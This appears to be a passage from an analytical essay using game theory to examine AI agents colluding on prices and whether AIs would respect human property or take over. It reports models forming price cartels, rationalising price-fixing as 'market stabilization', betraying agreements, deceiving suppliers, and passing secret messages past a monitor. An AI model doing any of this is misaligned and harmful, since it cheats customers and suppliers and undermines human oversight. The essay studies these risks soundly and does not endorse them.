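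The threat of fines protects the town only while the town can impose them. Suppose restraint benefits only the town and costs each firm 4 a round, and the firms restrain themselves because the town would otherwise fine them. A firm that could escape the fines permanently, perhaps by getting the law changed, would save 4 in every later round. Those savings are worth 4δ / (1 − δ), or 36 if the firm's δ is 0.9 and 396 if it is 0.99, so the more patient firm would pay 11 times as much to get rid of the fines. The folk theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the same players meet in every round with the same options.

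People are in a similar position if their only power over an AI agent is an off switch that it could disable. They would be safer if the agent also needed something they produce. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* describes this kind of protection.

### Cooperation that others don't want

Dafoe and colleagues give several examples of cooperation that harms outsiders. Cryptocurrencies and reputation systems on hidden websites help criminals trust each other. Bidders in an auction can fix the price between them. Interest groups can work together to transfer wealth from everyone else without producing anything.

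Even so, Dafoe and colleagues suggest that large and widely shared improvements in cooperation tend to do more good than harm. Cooperation benefits the participants directly, while the harm to outsiders is a side effect. Agents that learn to cooperate may also get better at threats and deception, but these skills partly cancel out when both sides have them. They also point to history, where larger cooperative groups, from single cells to modern states, seem to have outdone smaller ones.

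The argument is much weaker if the improvement isn't widely shared. If the ten firms' agents get better at both cooperation and threats while the townspeople stay as they are, the townspeople have no matching improvement to offset the agents' gains. And many large states grew by conquering their neighbours, so a group's success may harm those outside it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. This is broader than the usual meaning, which is secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. The agents don't have to intend harm or break a law, and they may want the same thing from the start. For example, an AI inspector might approve another AI's bad work because both have the same faulty goal. Several proposals for making AI safe rely on one system checking another, so this kind of collusion could undermine them.

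Researchers have tested price-fixing more than any other case. The sellers gain and the buyers are outsiders. A buyer can only refuse to buy, so its only guarantee is that it won't have to pay more than the product is worth to it.

### How patient a cartel has to be

Suppose n equal sellers offer the same product, and buyers choose the cheapest. The sellers agree to charge the monopoly price, which gives them the highest possible total profit, M per round. Each gets M/n. A seller that undercuts the others by a penny takes almost the whole of M for one round. The others then sell at cost for ever, so nobody makes any profit. The agreement holds if

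(M/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ M, which gives δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Number of sellers | δ needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.875 |
| 20 | 0.95 |

Ten sellers need a δ of 0.9, compared with 1/3 for the ten firms in Step 1, because a seller that cheats takes all its rivals' customers.

In other ways, a cartel is easier to sustain than an agreement to cut emissions. Rivals can see each other's prices on a website, while emissions are hard to measure. Software can also respond to a price cut within a day. With daily rounds, even an agent that lasts six months on average has a δ of about 0.994 (see Step 2), which is enough to sustain a cartel of more than 150 sellers. So AI agents may meet the conditions for cooperation more easily when they are raising prices than when they are cutting emissions.

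Products usually differ a little, which makes cheating less profitable. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market with four such sellers. Each earns 0.20 a round if all charge the monopoly price and 0.08 if they compete. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others keep theirs at the monopoly level earns 0.34. The most profitable cut, to about 1.60, earns slightly more and gives a threshold of about 0.56 instead of 0.75.

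Some evidence supports the prediction that larger groups find it harder to collude. In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, language models bid in repeated auctions without communicating. Small groups kept prices above the competitive level, but larger groups went back to competing.

### Sellers that never communicate

Economists distinguish explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, where they don't. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning algorithms can collude tacitly. As Lee describes it, they had two Q-learning agents (see Step 5) set prices in a repeated game. The agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level, punish a price cut, and then return to the high price. Other researchers have argued that some such results occur because the algorithms try too few alternatives, rather than because they learn to punish.

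German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms widely in 2017. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two stations. Lee adds that margins rose only when both stations had adopted the software.

Language models can reach high prices without long training. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that they can sustain these prices even when the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Standard pricing algorithms tend to end up competing in such markets.

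Anthropic tested groups of three to eight agents with the same wholesale costs, each told to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

For groups of three to eight, the formula gives thresholds between 0.67 and 0.875. But Anthropic doesn't report the agents' discount factor or how far prices rose. These omissions make the result without a channel harder to interpret, because sellers of identical products should end up charging the same price even when they compete. Buyers lose only if that price stays well above cost.

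### Agreements and betrayals

Andon Labs runs a test called Vending-Bench Arena, in which AI models manage competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email each other. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in an early case.

Later models behaved very differently from one another. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs with three models. Only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

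In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was unethical and illegal "even in a simulation". It later considered proposing price-fixing anyway and calling it "market stabilization". It sometimes justified bad behaviour by pointing out that the customers weren't real, so it might treat real customers better. Despite colluding, it finished behind both of the other models.

Some agents used an agreement to trick their competitors. In a test in July 2026, three models were selling drinks that they bought for $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. If every customer bought the cheapest drink, GPT-5.6 Sol would make 64 cents a bottle on all the sales instead of 65 cents on a third of them, so its profit would almost triple until the others responded.

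This is the temptation in the cartel formula. The simulation also has a fixed end date, so the theory predicts that agreements will unravel. The betrayal helped customers only slightly, since they still paid far more than the wholesale price.

Collusion has not simply increased as models have improved. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three newer models played four Arena games without colluding. Customers therefore faced no cartel, but all three models harmed their suppliers by deceiving them. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments.

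### When sellers use different models

If every seller runs the same model, the copies may easily settle on the same high price. Lee tested whether mixing models prevents this. In each run, four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. The models were the cheapest from four providers, set to use as little reasoning as possible. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

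The table puts the sellers' profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. For buyers, 0 means they did as badly as under a monopoly and 1 means they did as well as under competition.

| Models running the four sellers | Sellers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | −0.11 |
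| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Buyers can do badly even when sellers' profits are low. The all-GPT sellers let their prices drift to an average of 2.62, which drove customers away and left both sides worse off. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stuck at 3.00. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing.

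Mixing models didn't reliably protect buyers. Markets with Gemini and either Claude or DeepSeek had higher profits than the average of the corresponding single-model markets, because Gemini started at a high price and stopped cutting it early. Buyers did best when the market had one of each model. The effect of any particular mixture is uncertain, since none passes Lee's main statistical test after correction for the number of comparisons.

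Gemini gained less from this than its partners. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini's average price was 1.85 and DeepSeek's was 1.79. That small difference shifted about a quarter of the possible collusion gain from Gemini to DeepSeek.

Prices seem to have stayed high mostly because the agents stopped looking for anything better, rather than because of the threat of punishment that in theory keeps a cartel together. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini cut its price in response to only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude to only 18%. More capable agents might take advantage of this by undercutting, which would help buyers, or learn to punish undercutting, which would hurt them.

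Unequal patience also helps buyers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that language models with equal patience kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when their patience differed, and to 7% when one had better access to data than the other. In one pairing, the researchers told one agent to care only about immediate profit, and the patient agent settled for $1.65 instead of the $1.80 that collusion would have brought. So the short lives and changing preferences described in Step 2 may protect customers from cartels, even though they make it harder for AI agents to protect a shared climate.

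### Whether people are inside after all

The people AI agents act for are parties to whatever the agents agree, but other people affected may not be. In the pricing experiments, each agent tried to make money for its seller, and nobody bargained for the customers. An agent more loyal to its seller would have made things worse for the customers.

Krier's proposal, described in the introduction, would give everyone an agent. Buyers' agents could then, for instance, bind themselves as a group not to pay more than a certain price, instead of each refusing to buy on its own. That would raise the buyers' guarantee, because a cartel can't profit if all its customers stay away.

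But agents differ in skill. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this in a market where both sides had agents. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a budget of $100. Their agents then negotiated without asking them for approval. In the version where employees exchanged the real goods afterward, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

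Anthropic also ran versions in which each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are large for a market where the median price was $12. One Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same person for $38.

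The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to the prices it got.

The participants were colleagues trading unwanted belongings, and nearly half said they would pay for such a service. Most of them probably gained from trading, even with the weaker agent. An agent can therefore bring people into a deal without getting them an equal share of the gains. Competition between agents might normally fix this, but customers have little reason to switch from an agent they think is doing well.

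### What competition law can reach

Competition law generally bans agreements between rivals to fix prices. If AI agents agree on a minimum price by email, the messages are evidence, and a court could treat them much like messages between human managers. But if each agent works out separately that high prices are profitable, there may be no agreement to ban. A firm can usually match its rivals' public prices legally, so the penny-matching in Anthropic's experiment might well be legal.

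Recent changes to the law deal mostly with software that rivals share. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a US federal appeals court decided that Las Vegas hotels hadn't restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also makes it easier to start a case, because the complaint doesn't have to rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently. But whoever brings the case must still prove an agreement, so tacit collusion between separately run agents remains hard to challenge in court.

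It also isn't obvious whom the law should punish. Lee points out that the firm that led prices up gained least from the collusion, while the firm that gained most had only followed.

Reading the agents' messages would help catch explicit collusion, but the agents might learn to hide it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which one model had to pass a secret message to another while a third watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and the weaker GPT-3.5 18%, so newer models may be better at it.

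Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. Lee describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the agents' instructions did not reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did. Riemer, Tosato and colleagues argue in their position paper, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, that AI agents should have to be certified before they make market decisions. *How language model agents reshape price competition* adds that inspectors would have to examine how firms deploy their agents, as well as the models and their instructions. A model that competes in a test might collude when it faces different rivals.

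Authorities can also make collusion harder without proving that anyone colluded, for example by blocking a merger that would leave too few sellers. Under the formula above, a merger that reduces the number of equal sellers from four to three lowers the δ the sellers need to sustain collusion from 0.75 to 0.67.

Competition law could also hinder an agreement that protects people. If the ten firms reduce their harm by producing less, prices will probably rise. People living nearby would get cleaner air, but customers, who may live elsewhere, would pay more. An authority would see a cartel if it looked only at prices, and might overlook the price increase if it looked only at emissions.

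## Step 8: Ask whether rules that AIs keep among themselves would cover people

Competition law protects customers only while people can enforce it. If AIs come to hold most of the wealth and power, people's safety may depend on rules that AIs enforce among themselves. In *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that such rules could protect people even from AIs with very different values.

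Hanson compares living among very capable robots to retiring to another country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so it hardly matters to them whether the locals need those skills, but it does matter that nobody robs them. He says people could likewise live comfortably on their savings if the robots dealt with them under the same law that the robots used among themselves.

In a follow-up, *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he asks why workers don't band together to rob retirees today. The robbery would be hard to organise, so the retirees would need to own enough to make it worthwhile. A successful robbery would also make another easier to organise, so everyone would have to fear being the next victim. And because retirees have friends, families and business partners, they would probably hear of the plan early and find allies.

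Most people also care about some retirees and expect to retire themselves. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a LessWrong post fairly sympathetic to Hanson, points out that examples like this can't separate the effect of law from that of compassion. A better test would be how societies treat people whom the majority wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. The post guesses, without looking into it in detail, that law gives even these groups some protection.

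### Trade as a reason for peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a more direct reason for AIs to leave people alone, which is that the two sides can trade. Its model starts from current law, under which an AI is property that its owner can delete. Each of the two players, people and AIs, can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. People's payoffs are listed first.

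| | AIs attack | AIs ignore people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People ignore AIs** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect people to delete them. A promise not to delete them would cost people money, so the AIs would doubt that people would keep it. A contract not to attack wouldn't work either, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

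But a court can enforce small contracts, such as one for an AI to design a vaccine in return for computing time. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as companies already can. In their model, each trade brings each side 3, and trade continues until someone attacks. Attacking while the other side trades brings 5,000 but ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than 5,000, so continuing to trade is worth more than attacking.

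This count ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just mean more trades were needed, but that is true only for very patient players. Trading for ever is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994, so no number of trades is enough when δ is lower.

By the formula from Step 2, an AI that discounts at 5% a year and expects to last indefinitely is patient enough if it trades at least every four days or so. An AI that expects to last six months on average would have to trade about every two and a half hours. In other words, a year's trade has to be worth 5% of the prize from attacking for the first AI, but 205% for the second. An AI might be more patient if it had the right to sue anyone who deleted it, because it could then expect to last longer.

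Even with enough patience, mutual attack is still an equilibrium. An AI that is sure people will attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If all future trade is worth 10,000, trading is better if the AI thinks there is at least a one in six chance that people will trade too. If trade is worth only slightly more than 5,000, the AI has to be almost certain that they will. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would signal that people intend to trade.

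They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these studies were far closer in power than people and advanced AIs might be.

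All this depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AIs were better at every job. For example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might be able to do her own taxes in half an hour. But she would lose $500 in fees, so she is better off paying an accountant $300. Likewise, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for more valuable work.

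However, if the AI is short of something people need to survive, such as energy, it could lose more by keeping people alive than it gains from their work. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the energy supply, and that its rights would not protect people.

### Property rights when people no longer work

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs would leave people's property alone even if no AI wanted to hire people and they lived entirely on rent and dividends. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He reasons that robbing people would weaken the system that protects the AIs' own property. Each AI would have to wonder whether it was next, and anyone who feared robbery would have less reason to work or invest.

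Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the Constitution, take all that wealth and easily win any war that followed. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards.

He also thinks property rights would give companies a commercial reason to build trustworthy AIs. If AIs owned their wages, a company could recover its costs only by building AIs that chose to pay it back. In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the podcast host Daniel Filan questions whether property rights would add much protection, since a company that could train an AI to hand over its wages could probably train it to do whatever else the company wanted. Assadi replies that the values of later AIs might drift, even if the first ones were easy to train.

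Filan's main objection is that it's easy to draw a line between those who produce something and those who don't. If AIs did all the useful work, they could rob people without discouraging anyone who works. Assadi answers that productive AIs will become obsolete too. An AI that expects better models to replace it, but hopes to keep its savings, has a reason to oppose a rule that lets others rob those who produce nothing.

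But some AIs might never become obsolete, perhaps because they could keep upgrading themselves. Filan imagines that the best AIs do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40% and people do none. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages if the best ones robbed people. Filan points out that the best AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the freed computers. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy those computers first. He adds that the economy might always need small, cheap models for simple jobs, so the best AIs would have to rebuild the ones they destroyed.

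Even if Assadi is right, his argument protects only what people own. Someone with no property would still depend on taxes or charity.

### A rule that covers only AIs

Assadi's reply works against rules that protect only the useful, because an AI could become useless. No AI will ever become a person, so the reply doesn't work against rules that protect only AIs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). If you see a farmer take eggs from a hen, they say, you don't conclude that he will steal from you. AIs could just as easily respect each other's property while ignoring ours.

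Yudkowsky and Soares also ask us to imagine a city where, by law, mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions. We can predict that the humans in the city will end up with almost all the power, even without knowing how or when. They add that AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds or jointly build an enforcer (see Step 4). An AI that had robbed people could then prove to other AIs that it wouldn't rob them.

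Assadi thinks comparisons with animals are misleading. We don't trade with ants because they can't understand an offer, whereas people can. He also points out that a man selling ice cream on a beach may understand nothing about Amazon's systems, but Amazon doesn't rob him. However, the seller is protected by a state that Amazon didn't create and can't easily overrule.

Filan argues that if fear of being next were enough to prevent killing, people who worry about powerful AI should stop killing pigs, to avoid setting a bad example, but most haven't. Assadi replies that most people have never thought about the example they are setting, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. He also says that animals don't respect a rule against killing, so they can't expect its protection. But Filan notes that the fear of being next doesn't depend on how the victim behaves. The pig example suggests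 that this fear is weak when the victims are clearly a different kind of being.

### Either rule can be an equilibrium

Suppose each of the ten firms earns 6 a round by dealing with the others. In any round, it can also take 3 from the townspeople and 3 from another firm. The firms could enforce either of two rules:

- **The broad rule** forbids robbing anyone.
- **The narrow rule** forbids robbing firms but allows robbing people.

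Under either rule, the firms permanently cut off any firm that breaks it, which leaves that firm with nothing. They do the same to any firm that refuses to join in the punishment.

Under the broad rule, an honest firm gets 6 a round. A firm that robs both the town and another firm gets 12 once and then nothing, so the rule holds if δ is at least 1/2. Under the narrow rule, every firm robs the town and gets 9 a round. A firm that also robs another firm gets 12 once and then nothing, so this rule holds if δ is at least 1/4. Patient firms can sustain either rule, and they earn more under the narrow one.

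Assadi's argument is that the narrow rule might not stay where it is. Having excluded people, the firms might later exclude some of their own members. Suppose that, in each round, a firm has a probability h of being excluded and getting nothing from then on. The broad rule is at least as good for it if

6 / (1 − δ) ≥ 9 / (1 − δ(1 − h)), which gives h ≥ (1 − δ) / (2δ).

| Firm's δ | Risk of exclusion per round at which the broad rule is better |
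|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% |

Patience therefore helps people if robbing them sets a precedent that could endanger the firms themselves. A firm with a δ of 0.99 should prefer the broad rule even if it has only a 1 in 200 chance of becoming a victim each round. But if the line between AIs and people is so clear that no firm fears being excluded, the narrow rule is better for the firms, however patient they are.

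One firm also cannot choose the rule alone. Once the others enforce the narrow rule, a firm that spares the townspeople gives up 3 a round and gets nothing in return.

AIs might exclude people even when they could profit from dealing with them. *Spontaneous Discrimination*, by the economists Marcin Pęski and Balázs Szentes (2013), models a society where people meet at random and decide whether to form profitable partnerships. Everyone has a colour and a reputation that carries information about the colours of their past partners. Neither affects how profitable a partnership is. Even so, there can be equilibria in which people turn down partners of the other colour, because accepting one would deter future partners. An AI might likewise refuse a good deal with a person because other AIs would shun it. This is a problem for Salib and Goldstein and for Assadi, because people may be excluded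 even if they have something to sell.

In *A Theory of Equality Before the Law* (2021), Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky ask when a powerful elite would agree to obey the same laws as everyone else. In their model, the elite can punish others for not working hard but is exempt from punishment itself. Giving up this exemption makes members of the elite work harder. Cooperating with them then becomes more valuable, so everyone else works harder too, and the elite can gain overall.

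This mechanism works only if the people outside the elite do useful work. It could lead the best AIs to accept the same treatment as weaker AIs that work for them, but it gives them no reason to extend that treatment to people who produce nothing.

### What past expropriations suggest

The Alaska example is a thought experiment, so it can't show why states leave each other's property alone. Alaskans also work, vote, have relatives in other states and could fight back. Any of these might protect them even if other states didn't fear being next.

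Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The government took over industry without compensation and seized food from peasants. He says industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and the populations of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. But Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so the policy can't account for all of these declines. The government was also robbing the people who did the work, so this is good evidence against robbing producers, but it doesn't show what happens when producers rob people who live on rent.

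Japan's land reform after the Second World War is a closer match. The government forced landlords to sell much of their land at fixed prices, and inflation soon made the payments almost worthless. Other property stayed secure, and the economy grew quickly. The landlords kept their homes and their rights as citizens, so this was much milder than what people fear from AI. But it shows that a society can take property from people who live on rent without destroying everyone else's confidence that their own property is safe.

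Colonial Tasmania is a much darker case. British settlers took the island from its Aboriginal people in the early 19th century and killed many of them. The authorities moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died, though Aboriginal Tasmanians have descendants today. Assadi considers this the most plausible case of total expropriation that clearly benefited those who did it. He attributes it to a huge gap in technology and the lack of both a Tasmanian authority to negotiate with and a shared system of property. But the settlers still respected each other's property, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to behave the same way.

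The Cherokee had more of the protections that Assadi recommends. They had treaties with the United States, and many had adopted American methods of farming and government. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their land. The federal government forced most of them out anyway. Assadi argues that the removal was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American promises. That may be true, but white Americans didn't stop trusting their own property rights.

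American slavery shows that even very productive people can remain outside the law's protection. For over two centuries, slaveholders relied on secure contracts and property rights among themselves while treating other people as property, and it took a civil war to end the system. Race clearly marked who could be enslaved, so slaveholders had little reason to fear being enslaved themselves.

Assadi draws a different lesson from slavery, which is that denying AIs rights could provoke a revolt. After Nat Turner led a slave rebellion in Virginia in 1831, the state's legislators debated ending slavery. One speaker compared slavery to farming tigers, which might profit the farmer but endangers the neighbours. An AI company might similarly ignore risks that fall mostly on others. But Virginia kept slavery, so even a frightening revolt didn't persuade the legislators to extend rights.

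Conquerors don't usually take everything from the people they conquer. Assadi points out that the Spanish gave noble status to members of the Aztec royal family, and that some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. Conquerors often find it easier to tax people than to replace them. Filan asks whether people might therefore lose only part of their property to AIs. Assadi agrees that taking some of it can be economically rational, though he thinks this is much less likely if AIs have property rights.

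### What would decide which rule AIs keep

If powerful AI arrives suddenly, a single AI might be able to defeat everyone else, and it would need no rules. Assadi puts the chance of a rapid, self-sustaining jump in AI software at 5–10%. Such a jump requires each doubling of research effort to more than double the software's efficiency. He thinks recent data make it about as likely as not that this condition holds, but he expects progress to be harder if the supply of chips stays fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to predict whether one AI would come to dominate.

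A gradual arrival would also reduce the temptation to rob people. AIs that owned 10% of all wealth would become ten times as rich by taking the rest from people, while AIs that had already earned 90% would become only 11% richer.

**How varied AIs are.** *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* argues that a clear line between AIs and people is dangerous because each AI can tell which side the others will probably take, and can trust that robbing people won't lead to robbing AIs. A wide range of AIs, including some combined with people, would blur the line. The post warns against separate laws for AIs for the same reason. Hanson similarly wants AIs to live, work and borrow through the same institutions as people, because violence is more common between separate groups.

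*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein) suggests almost the opposite, including giving AIs their own territory. People and AIs could then recognise each other's borders and cities as limits on any war between them. Territory might make a war less destructive once there are two sides, but it could also make two sides more likely to form.

**How well AIs coordinate.** Law is stable partly because plotting against it is risky. Someone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority, and anyone they approach might report them. AIs could plot much more easily if they could check each other's intentions in private, or if a few AI models controlled most of the power. Assadi accepts that if AIs had no trouble coordinating, they would not need property rights. This is a problem for the hopeful claim, because the ability that lets AIs agree to protect the climate could also let them agree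 to exclude people.

Salib and Goldstein would reduce this danger by denying AIs a right to copy themselves, because large numbers of copies might easily act together. They would also deny AIs broad rights to privacy, which could make their power harder to judge, and to self-improvement, which could make it grow quickly.

**Whether people can still inflict losses.** Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each side expects to get 40% by fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. If the AIs' chance of winning rises to 90%, they expect to get 72% from war and people expect 8%, so people can hope for between 8% and 28% in a peaceful deal. Peace is still better for both sides, but people get much less from it.

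People who see this shift coming might attack while they still have an even chance. Goldstein expects such power shifts to be a major cause of conflict between AIs and people. If the AIs could bind themselves to the earlier split, people would have less reason to strike first. Commitment would then protect both sides, as long as people could check that the promise was binding.

People could also threaten to destroy things that AIs value. Computers are easier to wreck than land, and even weak groups can do a lot of damage through sabotage. Salib and Goldstein mention an automatic system that would destroy valuable resources if AIs took over, though a false alarm could set it off. They accept that no threat would deter an AI that could win quickly and with few losses.

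When Filan asked about the overall risk of human extinction or something similarly bad, Assadi guessed 5–10% if AIs have property rights and about twice that if they don't, which implies that about half the risk would remain even with property rights.

### How long either rule could last

People have often escaped from unjust rules because the rulers died, changed their minds, or lost a war. AIs might be able to prevent the first two. In 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could make it possible to lock in a set of values for a very long time. An institution run by AIs could store an exact record of its goals in many places, regularly check its members against it, and correct or replace any that drifted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more, as long as no outside power could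 overthrow it.

That would solve the problem from Step 2, where goals change a little with each new model. With exact copying and correction, all of the original goals could remain after ten thousand replacements. The same techniques could give AIs the lasting goals that make them patient and let them bind their successors to a rule.

AIs could make the narrow rule last as easily as the broad one. A rule with a 1% chance of ending each year lasts a century on average. If AIs reduced that chance to one in a million, it would last a million years. People would then have little hope of outlasting their exclusion under the narrow rule. A permanent broad rule would make them much safer, but it could also preserve the distribution of property at the time it began. If AIs did all the paid work, families that owned nothing then might have no way to acquire anything later.

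## Step 9: Test the case of a habitable planet

AI-run firms can respect everyone's property and still make a place unlivable, because nobody owns the air or the climate. They might heat the planet, poison rivers or change the atmosphere. Whether patient firms would agree to stop depends on how much of the damage falls on them.

### What people need and what machines need

| | People | Machines |
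|---|---|---|
| **Temperature** | Die within hours in extreme humid heat | Tolerate more heat, but cooling costs more |
| **Air** | Need oxygen and little poison | Need dry air without dust or corrosive gases |
| **Water** | Need fresh water for drinking and crops | Need cooling, which can use seawater or recycled water |
| **Living things** | Need crops, soil and pollinators | Need none directly |
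| **Weather and coasts** | Need safe homes and harvests | Need working power lines, factories and ports |

The overlap is greatest in the last row, since a flood that destroys a town may also destroy its power station. Some pollutants, such as sulphur gases, also damage lungs and corrode circuits, but lead in drinking water harms children without affecting a computer.

Machines can be more reliable in conditions that would kill people. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft ran a data centre in a sealed container of nitrogen on the seabed off Orkney. Its servers failed at one eighth the rate of similar servers on land. Microsoft suspected this was partly because nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen, and partly because nobody was there to bump into the equipment.

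Heat could become a problem even if industry stopped emitting greenhouse gases, because almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. If AI-run industry used a hundred times as much, all from nuclear power, it would add about 4 watts per square metre. That is roughly the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C. Industry could spend more on cooling to keep its machines running, but that wouldn't protect crops from the heat.

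For now, AI-run firms depend on human workers, customers and owners, so they have many reasons to care about what people need. They will have fewer reasons as machines take over more of the work.

Firms may also be able to protect themselves for less than it costs to stop the damage. In the original ten-producer example, full restraint gives each firm a benefit of 10 for a cost of 4, so each gets 6. Suppose a firm could instead protect its machines from all the damage for 3, with filters and better cooling. It would get 10 − 3 = 7, so the firms would prefer to protect their machines and leave the people nearby exposed to the damage.

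### When restraint is worth too little to the firms

Let b be the benefit that each firm gets from one firm's restraint. The original example used b = 1. If all ten firms restrain themselves, each gets 10b − 4. A firm that cheats alone gets 9b, and if nobody restrains itself, each gets 0. The grim-trigger condition from Step 1 becomes

δ ≥ (4 − b) / 9b.

| Benefit to each firm from one firm's restraint | Payoff to each if all restrain | δ needed |
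|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −1 | impossible |

If b = 0.3, full restraint leaves each firm with −1, which is worse than no restraint. A firm can always get at least 0 by refusing to restrain itself, so no equilibrium can give it −1, however patient it is. Better monitoring doesn't help, and even firms that could bind themselves perfectly wouldn't want to agree to full restraint.

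This calculation doesn't include people's losses, however large they are. Patient AI firms might therefore cooperate well to get rid of gases that corrode their circuits, while continuing to release chemicals that cause cancer.

### Paying the firms

People could change this by paying the firms. If b = 0.3 and people pay each firm 2 a round, full restraint gives each firm 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. Suppose that if any firm cheats, people permanently stop paying all ten and the firms abandon restraint.

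If people pay at the start of each round, a cheating firm keeps the 2 and also gets 0.3 from each of the nine others, a total of 4.7. The agreement holds if

δ ≥ (4.7 − 1) / 4.7 ≈ 0.79.

If people pay only after checking that the firm has restrained itself, cheating brings just 2.7, and the threshold falls to

δ ≥ (2.7 − 1) / 2.7 ≈ 0.63.

Larger payments lower the threshold further.

| Payment to each firm | δ needed if people pay in advance | δ needed if people pay after checking |
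|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0 |

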